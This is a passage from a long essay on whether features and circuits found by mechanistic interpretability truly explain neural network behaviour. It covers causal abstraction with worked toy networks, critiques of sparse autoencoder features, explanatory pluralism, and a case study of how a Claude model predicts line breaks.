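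The researchers also removed the circuit at various points in training and, separately, removed everything else. The circuit had formed before accuracy on unseen sums reached its final level. A penalty on large weights then gradually cleared out the memorised answers. The network therefore contained both memorised answers and a general rule for a time, and the researchers could use these removals to measure how much each contributed. The rule explains why the network gets unseen sums right, which a list of its answers could not explain.

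This tiny network, trained on a single mathematical task, is an especially favourable case. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training excluded one opening, which accounts for a quarter of all possible games, but it still predicted legal moves in games that began that way. Linear probes could read from its internal state whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's. When researchers changed a disc in this internal representation, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. Towards the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this representation and more on shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz expect language models generally to mix principled circuits with shortcuts, so a correct account of the circuit alone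 may still miss part of the behaviour.

### Causal abstraction, worked by hand

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network's low-level details and when it is a "just-so" story. Their answer is the most precise version of the view that features and circuits explain a network's behaviour.

Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable V. A researcher proposes a mapping, which consists of a set of activations Z and a function τ that translates each value of Z into a value of V. She picks two inputs, a base b and a source s. She runs the network on s and records Z. Then she runs it on b, but replaces Z with the recorded value and lets the later layers finish. This is an interchange intervention, the same operation as patching. She makes the matching change in the algorithm, giving V the value it has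 for s. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under this mapping, if the two always give the same answer:

network(b, with Z taken from s) = algorithm(b, with V taken from s)

for every b and s. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, this must also hold when she swaps several at once, possibly from different sources. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two sides agree.

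Take the task (a AND b) OR c, where each input is 0 or 1. The obvious algorithm first computes M = a AND b and then answers yes if M or c is 1. Network A has two hidden units and follows the same plan:

h = ReLU(a + b − 1), g = c; answer yes if h + g > 0

Network B has three:

h = ReLU(a + b − 1), p = ReLU(1 − a − c), q = ReLU(1 − b − c); answer yes if p + q = 0

Both networks give the correct output for all eight inputs. In both, h always equals M, so a probe would find "a AND b" in either. But nothing in network B uses h. Network B computes (a OR c) AND (b OR c), which is logically equivalent to the task.

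The researcher maps h to M and starts swapping values. Her first base input is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, for which the answer is no, and her source input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. In the algorithm, the swap changes M from 0 to 1 and the answer to yes. In network A, it changes h from 0 to 1 and the answer to yes, which matches the algorithm. In network B, h also changes from 0 to 1, but p is still 1 and the answer is still no, so network B does not use h as the algorithm uses M.

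| Base (a, b, c) | Source (a, b, c) | Algorithm | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes |

She cannot rescue the account by looking for M in p and q, because the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1 both leave p and q at zero, but M is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The right account of network B has two different variables, "a OR c" and "b OR c".

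The last row of the table shows a weakness of the accuracy score. When c is 1 in the base, the answer is yes whatever M is, so swapping M tests nothing. Only 12 of the 64 possible pairs should change the answer. Network A agrees with the algorithm on all 64. Network B agrees on the 52 where the answer should stay the same, so a unit that does nothing still scores 81 per cent. An accuracy score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for an irrelevant part of the network.

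Networks can also fail for a subtler reason. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small network for "a AND b" whose hidden units are 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.05a + 0.5b. It outputs yes if their sum exceeds 1. The network is right on all four inputs, and one might map the first unit to a and the second to b. But taking the first unit's value from the input a = 1, b = 0 and the second's from a = 0, b = 1 gives a sum of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs no where the algorithm outputs yes. Six of the 32 swaps fail like this. A single training step that penalised such failures made all 32 succeed without changing any of the network's ordinary outputs.

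This failure wouldn't matter for an account of only those four inputs, because no ordinary input produces 0.45 and 0.5 together. It does matter for an account of how the parts combine in general, because the swap shows that each unit depends slightly on the other input.

In trained networks, a variable rarely sits in a neuron of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activation space before each swap and rotates it back afterwards. For a variable that lies along one direction v, of length one, the new activation is

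x(b) + [(x(s) − x(b)) · v] v

An interchange intervention along a direction v replaces the base activation's component along v with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can test a feature in the field's usual sense of a direction in activation space. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits that work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

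Perfect scores are unlikely in large networks, and an average can hide what went wrong. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results of individual swaps to divide the inputs into those where an interpretation works and those where it fails, then look for what distinguishes the two groups. This is more useful than a single percentage for combinatorial behaviour, where researchers want to know which combinations an account covers.

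### Why an implemented algorithm explains

Passing the swap test shows that an algorithm and a network respond alike to interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that this match makes a computational account explanatory. They accept Woodward's test, and an algorithm implies many claims about what would happen if one of its variables changed. These claims apply to the network only if the network implements the algorithm. They define implementation as causal abstraction, allowing for a change of coordinates such as a rotation. When this relation holds exactly, every what-if question about the algorithm's variables has the same answer in the network, so the algorithm can be used to work out how to control the network.

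One example is a task from animal psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is yes for "two matching shapes, two matching faces", and also for "two different shapes, two different faces". A natural algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then compares the results. Critics had doubted that neural networks could learn to do this for new objects, but some trained networks did. Researchers could not match the algorithm to any grouping of whole neurons in one of these networks, but after they rotated its hidden layer, they found that the algorithm was a causal abstraction of the network.

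A part's causal role also helps settle what it represents. In the algorithm, the variable for the second pair carries information about whether its faces match, and the final comparison uses that information. The variable can also be wrong, and if someone sets it to "different" when the faces match, the answer changes accordingly. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the activations corresponding to the variable inherit its meaning. That would turn "represents", one of Craver's filler terms, into a claim that experiments can test.

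Geiger, Harding and Icard do not think that implementation is enough for a good explanation. If any mapping is allowed, even absurd algorithms count as implemented, as a later section discusses. We also usually want to know what a system will do in cases we have not observed. Suppose a child who has succeeded with shapes and faces now sees shapes and arrows. If she uses the general algorithm and can tell up from down, she should succeed again. If she fails, her internal variable stood for sameness only within some narrower range. To support predictions like this, they say, the mapping must pick out parts that are native to the way the system works, so that new inputs lead to the right internal values. They regard linear mappings as a plausible but provisional way of finding such parts.

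This qualification is sensible, but much of the difficulty then lies in determining whether a mapping is native. Researchers can test whether an algorithm and a network agree under a given mapping, but they have no equally clear test of whether the mapping is native, except to check how well the resulting account predicts new cases.

### What would refute an account

A circuit or algorithm counts as an explanation in this sense only if the answer to at least three of the five questions is yes. Its parts must be the model's own, their joint effects must follow from the account, and the account must match the computation the model performs. The swap test bears on all three if it includes swaps of several variables at once. An account of combinatorial behaviour must also predict what happens with new combinations.

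People who think features and circuits explain a network's behaviour disagree about whether more than one account of the same network can be correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique, so they should expect the evidence to eventually favour one account. Geiger, Harding and Icard can accept that a network implements several algorithms, some of which explain its behaviour better than others. They still need evidence against a rival account that makes different predictions about new inputs.

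A single account is easy to refute in principle. One failed swap refutes an exact claim of causal abstraction, as it did for network B. An approximate claim fails if an irrelevant part of the network would be at least as accurate, or if the claim breaks down on the combinations it was meant to cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also reject an account that gives the right outputs but the wrong intermediate activations. Olah and colleagues would have had to give up their account of curve detection if the handmade weights had failed to detect curves.

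The view as a whole is harder to refute, because a researcher whose account fails can always look for another. The most damaging discovery would be that networks that generalise well depend mostly on concepts people cannot grasp, even with good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts and accept that mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if such concepts made up most of what matters in a network.

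## The case that features only redescribe

Feature accounts could fail even if networks contained no alien concepts. In Apollo Research's 2025 essay on activation spaces, Chughtai and Bushnaq say that the usual methods find structure in the activations that the model may never use. Lewis Smith thinks that naming a feature leaves open how a network detects whatever the feature stands for. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that a large model can be explained briefly in terms of its parts. These arguments need separate replies. For example, a method that found the features a model really uses would answer Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument but not the other two.

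### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq object to methods, such as sparse autoencoders, that decompose one layer's activations regardless of what the rest of the network does with them. They argue that such methods tend to find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". In principle, one could identify features of the model by drawing its whole computation as a graph, with a node for each feature, and choosing the features that make the graph simplest.

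Their simplest example is a model that computes a function of two numbers, x and y. In the data, the pairs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as independent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the curve is y = x² and the model computes x + y. The data then include (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), but never (2, 1). Anyone who studies the activations will see the curve, and a sparse autoencoder may learn a latent for each short stretch of it. These latents describe the data well, but the model only adds, so it gives 3 for (2, 1) as reliably as it gives 6 for (2, 4). An account based on stretches of the curve offers no prediction for (2, 1), even though x = 2 and y = 1 each appear in the data.

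Real data contain far more relationships than a model of limited size can learn to use. These relationships leave traces in the activations even when the model doesn't use them, because activations are only transformed inputs. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully understanding a model's activations could be harder than understanding the model. Even when the model uses a curve in its activations, it may divide the curve differently from the autoencoder. For example, the autoencoder might cover the curve evenly with 500 latents while later layers use 100 directions, most coarser than the latents but a few much finer.

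In another example, the computation itself creates the misleading structure. A network takes a number x, and ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². One way to do this is

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9)

This sum equals x² for whole numbers from 0 to 10 and follows straight lines between them. For x = 3 it gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, and for x = 2.5 it gives 6.5 instead of 6.25. The ten activations form a vector in ten dimensions, but the next layer depends on only one direction, set by the weights (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes at right angles to that direction, such as raising the first neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1, do not affect the output. The activations alone do not show which direction matters, so an autoencoder would more likely learn latents for different ranges of x.

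In a network this small, one can simply look at the outgoing weights. That becomes much harder if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, with ten neurons for each function, because each neuron contributes to 20 functions on average. Many latents would still get plausible labels, since they would fire on inputs related to one function or another, but their connections to the next layer would look tangled.

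### Why sparsity favours combined features

The most important example for combinatorial behaviour has four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Later layers read colour and shape independently, so the model's features are red, blue, square and circle. An autoencoder with four latents could learn one for each of these features or one for each object.

The sparsity penalty favours one latent per object. If the four feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the activation for a blue square is v(blue) + v(square). With separate latents, two are active, each with a coefficient of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A combined latent must also have length one, so its direction is (v(blue) + v(square))/√2, its coefficient is √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries have four entries and can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so adjusting λ does not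 change which one the penalty favours.

The combined dictionary makes a worse explanation. If later layers treat colour and shape independently, changing red to blue has the same effect on a square as on a circle, which follows directly from an account with separate features. A researcher with combined latents would have to measure four effects before noticing that the two differences happen to match. She would be treating the network like Aizawa's second mind, which has an unrelated symbol for each thought.

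Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that autoencoders do not always combine features. If each input contains three features from one group and three from another, a dictionary of pairs needs 3 × 3 = 9 active latents, while a dictionary of separate features needs only 3 + 3 = 6. Even then, the model might be using the pairs. They claim that the sparsest dictionary, whether of pairs or of separate features, need not be the one the model uses.

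Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested two sets of two features in a tiny network whose true features they knew. Their autoencoders nearly always learned pairs of features rather than the separate ones, even when they varied the penalty and the learning rate a hundredfold. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the autoencoders found the true features more often, but not reliably. This may be an unusually hard case, because with only two features in each set, there are no more pairs than separate features. With larger sets each pair becomes rare, and Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features.

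Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that many of the directions an autoencoder learned from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, looked like combinations. They took all 49,152 directions and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each one from about four more basic directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of the basic directions, another language model picked the right original direction out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the basic directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original ones. A direction that researchers can break down may also still be a unit for the model. Most facts about Einstein do not follow from his being a famous German scientist,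 so a layer that recalls them needs something specific to him.

Latents in a dictionary can also develop gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once more specialised latents cover them. An explanation based on this latent would suggest that the model does not treat dates as numbers, even though only the dictionary has changed.

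Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They theorise that latents that mix several features should separate into stable ones as the dictionary grows. About 70 per cent of the directions in their 4,096-entry dictionaries had close matches in all five larger dictionaries. A latent for the prefix "a" faded in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in large ones. The fading stopped when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active entries, so too strict a limit on active entries had probably caused it.

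These results count against the idea that larger dictionaries only contain ever more specific combinations. But the theory assumes that researchers allow about as many active entries as the true features require, which in the example of the four objects means two. Peng and colleagues also studied embeddings that are the final output of their models, so no later layer uses them. A feature could be stable there because it is common in the data. (A later section covers experiments on networks with random weights, which address this more directly.)

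### Interventions and other ways of dividing things up

Some readers of the Apollo Research essay replied that interventions can distinguish features of the model from features of the data. A researcher who sets x to 2 and y to 1 would soon find that the model ignores the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that steering gives some evidence that a latent has an effect, but does not easily distinguish a true feature from a direction close to it. The "blue square" direction lies at 45 degrees to "blue", so steering along it would make the model respond as if an object were both bluer and squarer. A researcher expecting a colour feature would predict the first effect and might not check for the second.

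That is a fair criticism of steering, but a stricter test would expose the mistake. If she took "blue square" for a colour direction and swapped in its value from a red circle, the shape would disappear along with the colour. Interventions can therefore refute a proposed feature, but they do not provide a better one. One reader pointed out that a reliable test would still help people improve the methods for finding features.

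Other readers thought the exact breakdown matters less, because someone who knows how red squares and red circles affect later features can work out the effect of red. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that one could say the same of raw neurons. Neurons capture the activations without error, and every direction is a weighted sum of them, yet a list of neurons does not explain a model. In their view, explaining a model consists of working out from later computations how the pieces belong together.

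On combinatorial behaviour, Chughtai and Bushnaq have the stronger argument in this exchange. Knowing that a model somehow represents red helps us monitor it for red, but does not explain why the model can handle a red object that was not in its training data. They agreed that their examples are not conclusive, which is why the title of their essay includes "may be".

Bushnaq has also questioned whether a model must have a single dictionary. He imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to anything large, including houses. With a dictionary of animals, the circuits for facts are easy to describe, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections. With a dictionary of attributes, the circuit that reads size is easy to describe,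 but one that looks up facts about elephants needs fifty connections. Combining the two lists into one dictionary fails because either list already adds up to the whole activation.

Critics objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, because it could not distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq agreed that the model could not freely combine an elephant with any attributes, but argued that some of its circuits still depend specifically on the elephant direction. He would look for the computations first and infer the features from what they read and write, much as weight-based methods like the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) try to do.

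### Funes and the Arabic feature

Smith's argument would apply even to features that a model certainly uses. He worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he published his essay on the "strong feature hypothesis" in 2024. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he doubts that a large enough catalogue of directions, each with a single meaning, would describe the whole computation. He thought that many research plans assumed it would, though few people had said so.

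Saying that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature partly describes how the network represents its result, but not how it reaches that result. The feature might respond to Arabic letters, in which case it would also fire on Persian, or it might depend on grammar, which would be much harder to explain. Similarly, saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain how it causes sleep.

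Smith compares cataloguing features to what Funes does in Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious". Funes has a perfect memory but cannot think in abstractions. He gives each number its own name, such as Olimar or the Whale, and does not understand when the narrator tells him that this is the opposite of a number system. With ten digits and a rule about their positions, we can read a number we have never seen before, whereas Funes would have to learn another name. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one latent for every activation vector in its training data. It would reconstruct them all perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

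He also doubts that researchers can tell what a feature means from the texts that activate it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. One has to know the program to see what the counter is for. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. The passages that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower meaning, so a label based on those passages would have missed the latents' role in grammatical agreement.

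### Where the regress stops

A regress underlies these examples. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to know how the feature comes to respond to that concept, and adding another feature only repeats the question. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent something tacitly, by behaving in the right way, without any part that stands for it. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move on the imagined board is about as hard as choosing one on the real board, so at some point other processes must produce the right moves without consulting a further picture. Smith's other example is the chess program AlphaZero. If it ranks one move above another because a search 200 moves deep came out slightly better, we can read off the ranking, but the program may not represent the reason anywhere.

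The regress is a good objection to an account that gives only a label, but it is much weaker against one that also specifies the feature's inputs and effects. In network A from the previous section, we do not have to ask how the unit h understands "a AND b", because the formulas show how the inputs set h and how h affects the answer. Each further question takes us back to an earlier layer, and the number of layers is finite, so the questions end at the input. We might trace the Arabic feature to features for common words and endings, trace those to tokens, and then show how the feature makes Arabic continuations more likely. Smith could accept this account, since he regards a feature's inputs as an important part of understanding it.

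Few features have such an account. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) observes that finding a feature in the activations does not directly reveal which weights create, use or transform it. Some features may also depend on thousands of small contributions with no common theme, in which case the full specification would be a long stretch of arithmetic. That would end the regress, but the explanation would no longer be in terms of named features. Researchers understood the inputs to the curve detectors in InceptionV1 well enough to set the weights by hand, but the inputs to a feature that depends on grammar could easily have no such pattern.

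Tacit representation is a weaker objection to feature-level accounts than it sounds. None of the parts that produce network B's output stands for "a AND b", but there is still a short, correct account of the network in terms of two other variables. Dennett's point is therefore a reason not to expect a feature for each term in our own description of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network has no features worth finding.

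Smith later thought his essay had been too cautious and that its title should have called the hypothesis wrong. He now thought the regress was probably fatal to any version in which each feature has one meaning that people can understand. He found a version that leaves the meaning of features open more defensible, but remained sceptical of it. He still thought autoencoders were a useful approximation for exploring a model. He also advised researchers to start from what representations do, because their function gives them meaning. Under that approach, the regress is a reason to study circuits, and it does little to weaken the case for well-understood ones.

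### A terabyte and a paragraph

Circuits might still be too large for anyone to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, compare AI models with other complex systems, which have enormous numbers of parts and many weak, nonlinear connections between them. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another, because too many small influences affected the choice.

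Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an explanation short enough to keep in mind can capture an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they suggest, a much simpler model might have done the same job. They expect any short account to leave out the unusual cases, which much of the model's complexity exists to handle. The Explanatory View of Ayonrinde and Jaburi starts from the opposite assumption.

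The comparison of lengths is misleading, because nobody has to explain a whole model in one paragraph. The same weights store information about capital cities, recipes and programming languages, which an account of verb agreement can ignore. Some researchers accept that a complete manual for a ten-terabyte model might itself run to ten terabytes, and they expect AI systems to do most of the work of producing it. A question about a millionth of the network might need only ten megabytes of that manual, which is long for a book but manageable as a reference work.

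A short explanation also doesn't show that a network's method is simple. The network that learned addition modulo 113 has a short explanation, but it uses roundabout trigonometry to do what a programmer could do in one line of code. It does so because training produces a network that works, which need not be the simplest one.

The weather is also a better example for the other side. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they explain a storm by fronts and areas of low pressure, which have their own causes and effects. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to an earlier critic, makes the same point about bridges. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand from its rods and joints, without considering the crystals in the steel, because small-scale events affect the structure only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. The essay presents it as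 plausible that neural networks have similar levels, but does not claim that this is more likely than not.

Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity across many neurons. Such a pattern is usually a direction in activation space, which is what most of the field means by a feature. Their argument is therefore mainly against explaining models through single neurons and small circuits. They may reply that they use these patterns for control and don't claim to have explained the model.

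In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers similar doubts by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed and built by people. He thinks they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. These properties are a good reason to expect progress, since researchers can record and alter anything in a network. They are not much reason to expect short explanations, because a strong cipher has the same properties.

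Unusual cases remain a serious problem. An account of agreement that covered 99 per cent of the ten million sentences in the earlier example would miss 100,000 of them. A researcher can reasonably claim to have explained the sentences her account covers if she can say which ones they are without checking each in turn. If she could do so only by giving a list of exceptions almost as long as the list of answers, she would have explained very little, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about that behaviour.

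## Two other views: it depends on the question, or the explanation lies in training

Defenders and critics of feature accounts often assume that a network has one correct set of parts, and disagree about whether anyone can find it. Some philosophers reject the assumption and say that what counts as an explanation depends on what someone wants to know. Other researchers look for the explanation in the training process, because a list of a network's parts doesn't explain why it has them.

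### More than one way to divide a network

Interpretability researchers sometimes speak of "true" features or, borrowing from Plato, of carving a network at its joints. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call the assumption behind this language the One True Decomposition and see little reason to accept it. Biologists study life at several levels, including ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells. Someone who studies a whole circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single step, while someone who studies ion channels treats it as a complete mechanism, and neither description is more real.

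Explanatory pluralism is the view that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across one another. Williams and colleagues apply this view to sparse autoencoders, where a change of settings often splits one latent into several narrower ones. The network may simply have structure at several levels of detail, though researchers tend to take the splitting as a sign that they haven't found the right features yet. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect different decompositions to suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

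Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that what people need to know about a system depends on their interests, but stress that some questions require an account of how the parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the influential pixels would point to the label without showing why it outweighs the fruit. Researchers found the reason in neurons that respond to both images and text, and knowing about these neurons makes it easy to predict the effect of other labels.

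Kästner and Crook would like such an account of whole trained systems. Their main example covers only the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, but they regard the handmade version of that circuit as a severe test, one that the account would very probably have failed if it were false. So one can hold that the question determines which account we need without accepting weaker evidence for that account.

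### Models with parts that do not exist

In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf goes further and argues that a model can explain even if its parts match no physical parts. He is answering Craver, who thinks that a diagram whose boxes correspond to no real components is only a redescription or a how-possibly model.

Weiskopf replies that we can test such a diagram without looking inside the system. Suppose we break down a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and so on. We can test for each of these separately, and we may find that the child does division another way. Similarly, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN are both models of how people sort things into categories, but ALCOVE stores every example, while SUSTAIN can merge similar examples into one summary. Experiments on people's behaviour give evidence about which model is right, even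 though the brain probably spreads this storage over much of the cortex.

Both models also have a "gate" through which attention gives some properties more weight than others. The gate need not correspond to any single place in the brain, but experimenters can shift people's attention with rewards or distractions and detect the effect in several independent ways. Weiskopf concludes that the gate meets Craver's own criteria for a real part.

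Weiskopf's most extreme example is a model of object recognition that builds objects from simple shapes such as cylinders and cones. The model has to record which properties belong to the same shape, which is known as the binding problem. It does this by making the relevant units fire at the same time, using links that carry signals infinitely fast. The model's inventors knew that no such links exist. Weiskopf thinks this does no harm, because distant brain regions do synchronise their activity somehow. He is right if the question is which objects people will recognise from which angles. But the links are there to solve the binding problem, and the model does not explain how the brain solves it.

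Constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980, requires even less of a model. On this view, a theory need only be correct about what we can observe, so we can use it without believing in the hidden things it describes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* what this would mean for sparse autoencoders, though they do not adopt the view. Latents would be tools for organising and predicting what a model does, and we would not need to claim that they are the model's real concepts.

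How much this requires depends on which observations an account has to fit. If only outputs count, a table of the model's answers is enough. But researchers can also record every activation in a network and the result of any intervention, and an account that fitted all of those would come close to passing the swap test for causal abstraction. Joshi and colleagues give an example with BERT, an older language model. A linear probe could read parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but removing the information that such probes use had little effect on the model's word predictions. A "part-of-speech feature" would therefore be adequate for predicting the label but not the effect of removing the feature.

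### How a Claude model decides where to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes one computation in two ways, so it is a good test of pluralism. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a line ends where the next word would not fit. A language model receives only tokens, without character counts or a picture of the page. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks well by the third line, at every width tested between 15 and 150 characters. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

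Gurnee and colleagues first described this computation with features from a dictionary of ten million. Ten of these features track the position in the line. One is active from roughly the 35th to the 55th character, and another from the 45th to the 65th. Other features represent the width of the previous line. Together, the position and width features activate features for being close to the limit. These combine with a feature for saying "aluminum" to activate a feature that predicts a line break.

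Two neighbouring position features were usually active at once, which suggested that the features were approximating something continuous. So Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation. The ten features approximate this curve fairly closely, with slight kinks, and the relative strengths of the active features give the position between them.

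The curve makes it easier to see how the model compares position with width. Attention heads do this work. These are the units in an attention block that each select earlier tokens and copy information from them. In a simplified version, the curve is a plain circle, each character turns the position by 2 degrees, and widths lie on a matching circle. A head that turns the position forward by 8 characters before comparing it with the width gives the score

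score = cos(2° × (width − position − 8))

The score is highest when 8 characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. The head then reads from the last newline, which signals that the limit is near. With 40 characters left, the score falls to 0.44.

One such head is not enough, because the score is the same for 5 remaining characters as for 11. Haiku has the same problem, since one of its heads responds similarly to 5 and 17. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. A plain circle also separates neighbouring positions poorly, so the real curve twists through more dimensions. The network that learned addition modulo 113 used five frequencies for a similar reason.

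Finally, the model must compare the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases that need a break from those that don't. In 91 per cent of comparisons on real text, such a boundary gave a higher score to a token that should be a newline than to one that shouldn't.

### Ten features or one curve

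Each description makes some predictions easier than the other.

| Question | Ten position features | One curve |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the break in this prompt? | Named features, traced from the input to the prediction | Covers the counting, but not the choice of "aluminum" |
| Will a head work at a width nobody has tested? | One must add up the effects of each pair of active features | Yes, because the same turn works at every width |
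| Does the representation of position also depend on the line's width? | Yes, some latents prefer long lines | Not visible, because the curve averages over widths |

With ten width features and ten position features, the first description would need 100 interaction strengths, while the second would need one turn. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax". After finding one head, they also used the curve to predict that the model would need others, because a head's output can only be about as curved as its input. They then found those other heads. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B and uses its shape as a target for further training.

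But Gurnee and colleagues might never have found the curve without the features. They first tried probes and patching but made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and width. They learned what to look for from the features, although the labels alone were not much help. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on other models, found that automatic labels often miss a feature's role in counting.

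Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as views of the same object. Joshi and colleagues, who lean towards the view that science tells us about structure and not about things in themselves, compare such cases to Cartesian and polar coordinates. On that reading, the order of the positions, their spacing and the effect of the heads are facts about Haiku, and the choice between descriptions is a matter of convenience.

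This seems right as long as each description can be translated into the other. It would be wrong if someone claimed the ten features were independent. Independent features could occur in any combination, including "start of the line" with "end of the line", whereas Haiku's position features activate in sequence.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) turn this difference into a test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature for latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and one for breeds of dog in the second. In GPT-2, the days of the week lie on a circle that doesn't split cleanly in either way. Even in the rotation that makes its two coordinates most independent, they share almost one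 bit of information, whereas fully independent coordinates would share none.

This test examines only the activations, so Chughtai and Bushnaq could object that the model may not use the circle. To address this, Engels and colleagues intervened on similar circles in two larger models and found evidence that the models use them, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday. So whether several dimensions form one unit is partly a question of fact, even if the choice between describing a curve and describing a set of linked features that trace it is only a matter of convenience.

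Gurnee and colleagues add that the ten features are not arbitrary, because dictionaries of different sizes divide the positions into much the same ranges. This agreement shows that the method is consistent, but not that Haiku treats each range as a unit. The heads seem to act on the whole curve instead.

### Can a pluralist still reject a redescription?

If the question determines whether an account explains, one can defend almost any account by choosing a suitable question. Even opium's dormitive virtue would answer the question of what put a patient to sleep. Pluralism might then make it impossible to dismiss any account as mere redescription.

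Pluralists can reply that some answers fail once we have fixed the question. Gurnee and colleagues trained a linear probe that reads the position in the line from a single direction and accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in position. That is almost everything we need if we only want to know the position. But suppose we ask how Haiku detects the end of a line. If position and width each lay along a single direction, an attention head could in effect only multiply them. The product is 42 × 50 = 2,100 when 8 characters remain on a 50-character line, and 60 × 100 = 6,000 when 40 remain on a 100-character line. A large product therefore does not mean that the end is near, so for this question the probe's direction only redescribes the position.

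Weiskopf would also apply Woodward's test and ask for independent evidence of an account's parts. In a related argument against researchers who care only about practical results, Joshi and colleagues say that success on a test task is evidence about other cases only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. So even someone who wants only reliable predictions has a reason to care about what happens inside the model.

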